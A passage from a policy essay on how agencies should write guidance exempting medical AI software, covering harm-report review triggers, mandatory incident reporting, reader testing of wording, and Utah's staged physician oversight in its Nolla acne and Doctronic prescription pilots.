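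New evidence may arrive before the review date, so the policy also needs a trigger for early review. Suppose the agency expects about ten reports of serious harm a year. The number would exceed 15 by chance alone in about one year in 20. If the underlying rate of harm doubled, it would exceed 15 in about five years out of six. A trigger of 20 reports would cause almost no false alarms but would miss a doubling nearly half the time. A false alarm leads only to an extra review, so the lower trigger is better.

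Reports would also double if twice as many hospitals used the software, even with no increase in danger. The agency needs to know how many patients the software has ranked to distinguish wider use from greater danger, so the rewrite asks makers for that number each year.

### Incident reports

A trigger based on reports works only if firms are required to report. Guidance can recommend reporting, but the firms with the most to hide have the least reason to follow it. NHTSA could penalise Cruise for an incomplete crash report only because a binding order required the report.

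When an agency exempts a medical device, the simplest course is to leave any existing reporting duty in force. FDA did the opposite for wellness products, announcing that it would not check whether makers report injuries. The rewrite uses "must" for reporting, which the FDA and OMB rules allow because the duty comes from a regulation. Where no such duty exists, the agency can make reporting a condition of holding back enforcement or ask lawmakers for the power to require it, but it should not imply a duty it can't enforce.

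There is a good case for reporting because it depends less than the other measures on whether anyone reads the first page. It still misses many problems. If the software ranks a patient too low and the patient has a heart attack four hours later, the nurse may blame the crowded waiting room rather than the software. The agency also needs staff to read the reports.

### Comments and reader tests

Patients have few chances to object to an exemption once an agency has issued it. The Administrative Conference tells agencies to bear in mind that people outside the regulated industry can often comment meaningfully only when an agency first adopts an interpretation. It also tells agencies deciding where to seek other views to give priority to documents that make regulation less strict in practice.

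OMB requires agencies to invite comments and publish a response if guidance is likely to have an effect of $100 million a year on the economy, or to materially harm the economy or one of its sectors. An exemption for a dangerous but cheap piece of software could fall below that threshold. A better test for AI would be how much harm the exempted products could do. Collecting comments takes time, and the Conference warns that drafts can sit unfinished for long periods. To prevent this, it proposes that agencies state in the draft a date by which they will automatically adopt or withdraw it.

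Comments mostly come from people who already understand guidance, so they won't show how a hospital manager reads it. The agency could test this by giving the original to some managers and doctors and the rewrite to others, then asking everyone two questions.

- Has a government agency tested this product?
- May your hospital legally buy it?

Both answers matter, because a stern warning might correct the first and make the second worse. Suppose 40% of readers wrongly think the agency tested the product under the old wording and 25% do under the new one. About 150 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This test would cost little compared with a trial of triage software. The sample should include the people who decide whether to run a safety trial. Some of them should also see a vendor's brochure, since many buyers will learn about the guidance from one.

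Reader testing may be the most worthwhile of these measures because so little is known about which wording works. A test could show that readers still take the rewritten paragraph to imply a safety approval.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has put several of these ideas into contracts. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

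In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

This ties permission to accumulating evidence, though the early evidence is modest. If one in 200 prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would be a 61% chance of no such error among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of none among the first 500. Case counts of this size may be reasonable for acne creams, where a mistake usually does limited harm. For triage software that could miss heart attacks, an agency should want far more cases before a physician stops checking first. It should also set an error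 rate above which the checks do not loosen, because the number of patients treated does not show how well they were treated.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months from launch, "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of Nolla's use of AI. The company may not imply an endorsement in its advertising, but it may make factual statements, and truthfully saying that it operates under an agreement with the state could still impress patients. The headline of Bruce's article is accurate about the pilot, but someone who sees only "Utah approves" could easily think the state had vouched for the AI.

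The agreement bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. This matters because Rogers attributed part of the safety improvement in deregulated devices to makers' fear of lawsuits. The agreement also provides for state-vetted outside auditors and reports to the state.

#### The earlier pilot

Utah had already faced criticism over consultation. In January it had let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah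 Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal and it looked forward to involving the board more in the future. If the state had consulted the board first, the board might still have objected, but the two sides could have argued before patients were enrolled.

Doctronic gives the state case-by-case comparisons of the AI's decisions with the supervising clinicians'. According to Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that staged designs can make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That fairly describes a weekly sample. Whether it is a serious flaw depends on how many cases physicians check and how much harm an undetected error could do.

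#### What guidance can borrow

Ordinary guidance could recommend the same stages to hospitals. A hospital testing a triage tool could begin with nurses checking every ranking before anyone acts on it, compare the tool's decisions with theirs, and reduce the checks only after the tool meets a stated error rate. An agency could also copy the plain sentence denying endorsement. It has no contract it could use to stop a vendor from excluding liability, but it can advise hospitals to refuse contracts that exclude it.

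The rest needs legal authority. Utah can demand audits and control advertising because a statute lets it offer companies relief from a rule in exchange for a signed agreement. Each product also takes staff time, so the arrangement would be hard to repeat for hundreds of software makers. Because each agreement names one company, Utah needs its advertising rule more than most agencies would.

### Length and silence

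The rewritten paragraph is about three times as long as the original. Longer guidance can be harder to use, and a small firm might pay a lawyer to interpret conditions it would previously have understood itself. But most of the added text covers what a careful buyer or maker would have asked about anyway, and a manager in a hurry needs to read only the opening lines. An agency could also put the advice for buyers on a separate page, as long as both pages include the first sentence.

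A more serious worry is that agencies will respond to stricter drafting rules by publishing less guidance. Officials who have to consult, test their wording and commit to a review date may leave a question unanswered. Stern found that reviews of heart devices were shorter after FDA explained what evidence it wanted, and patients would lose if a demanding template discouraged that kind of help.

The requirements should therefore depend on what a document does. If FDA still reviews each product, guidance on what to submit needs little more than a sentence explaining that following it does not mean approval. A small correction to an existing policy needs no reader test. Guidance that lets a whole class of AI products reach patients without review should meet all the requirements. If that is too much work for an agency, it can keep reviewing the products until it has time to meet them.
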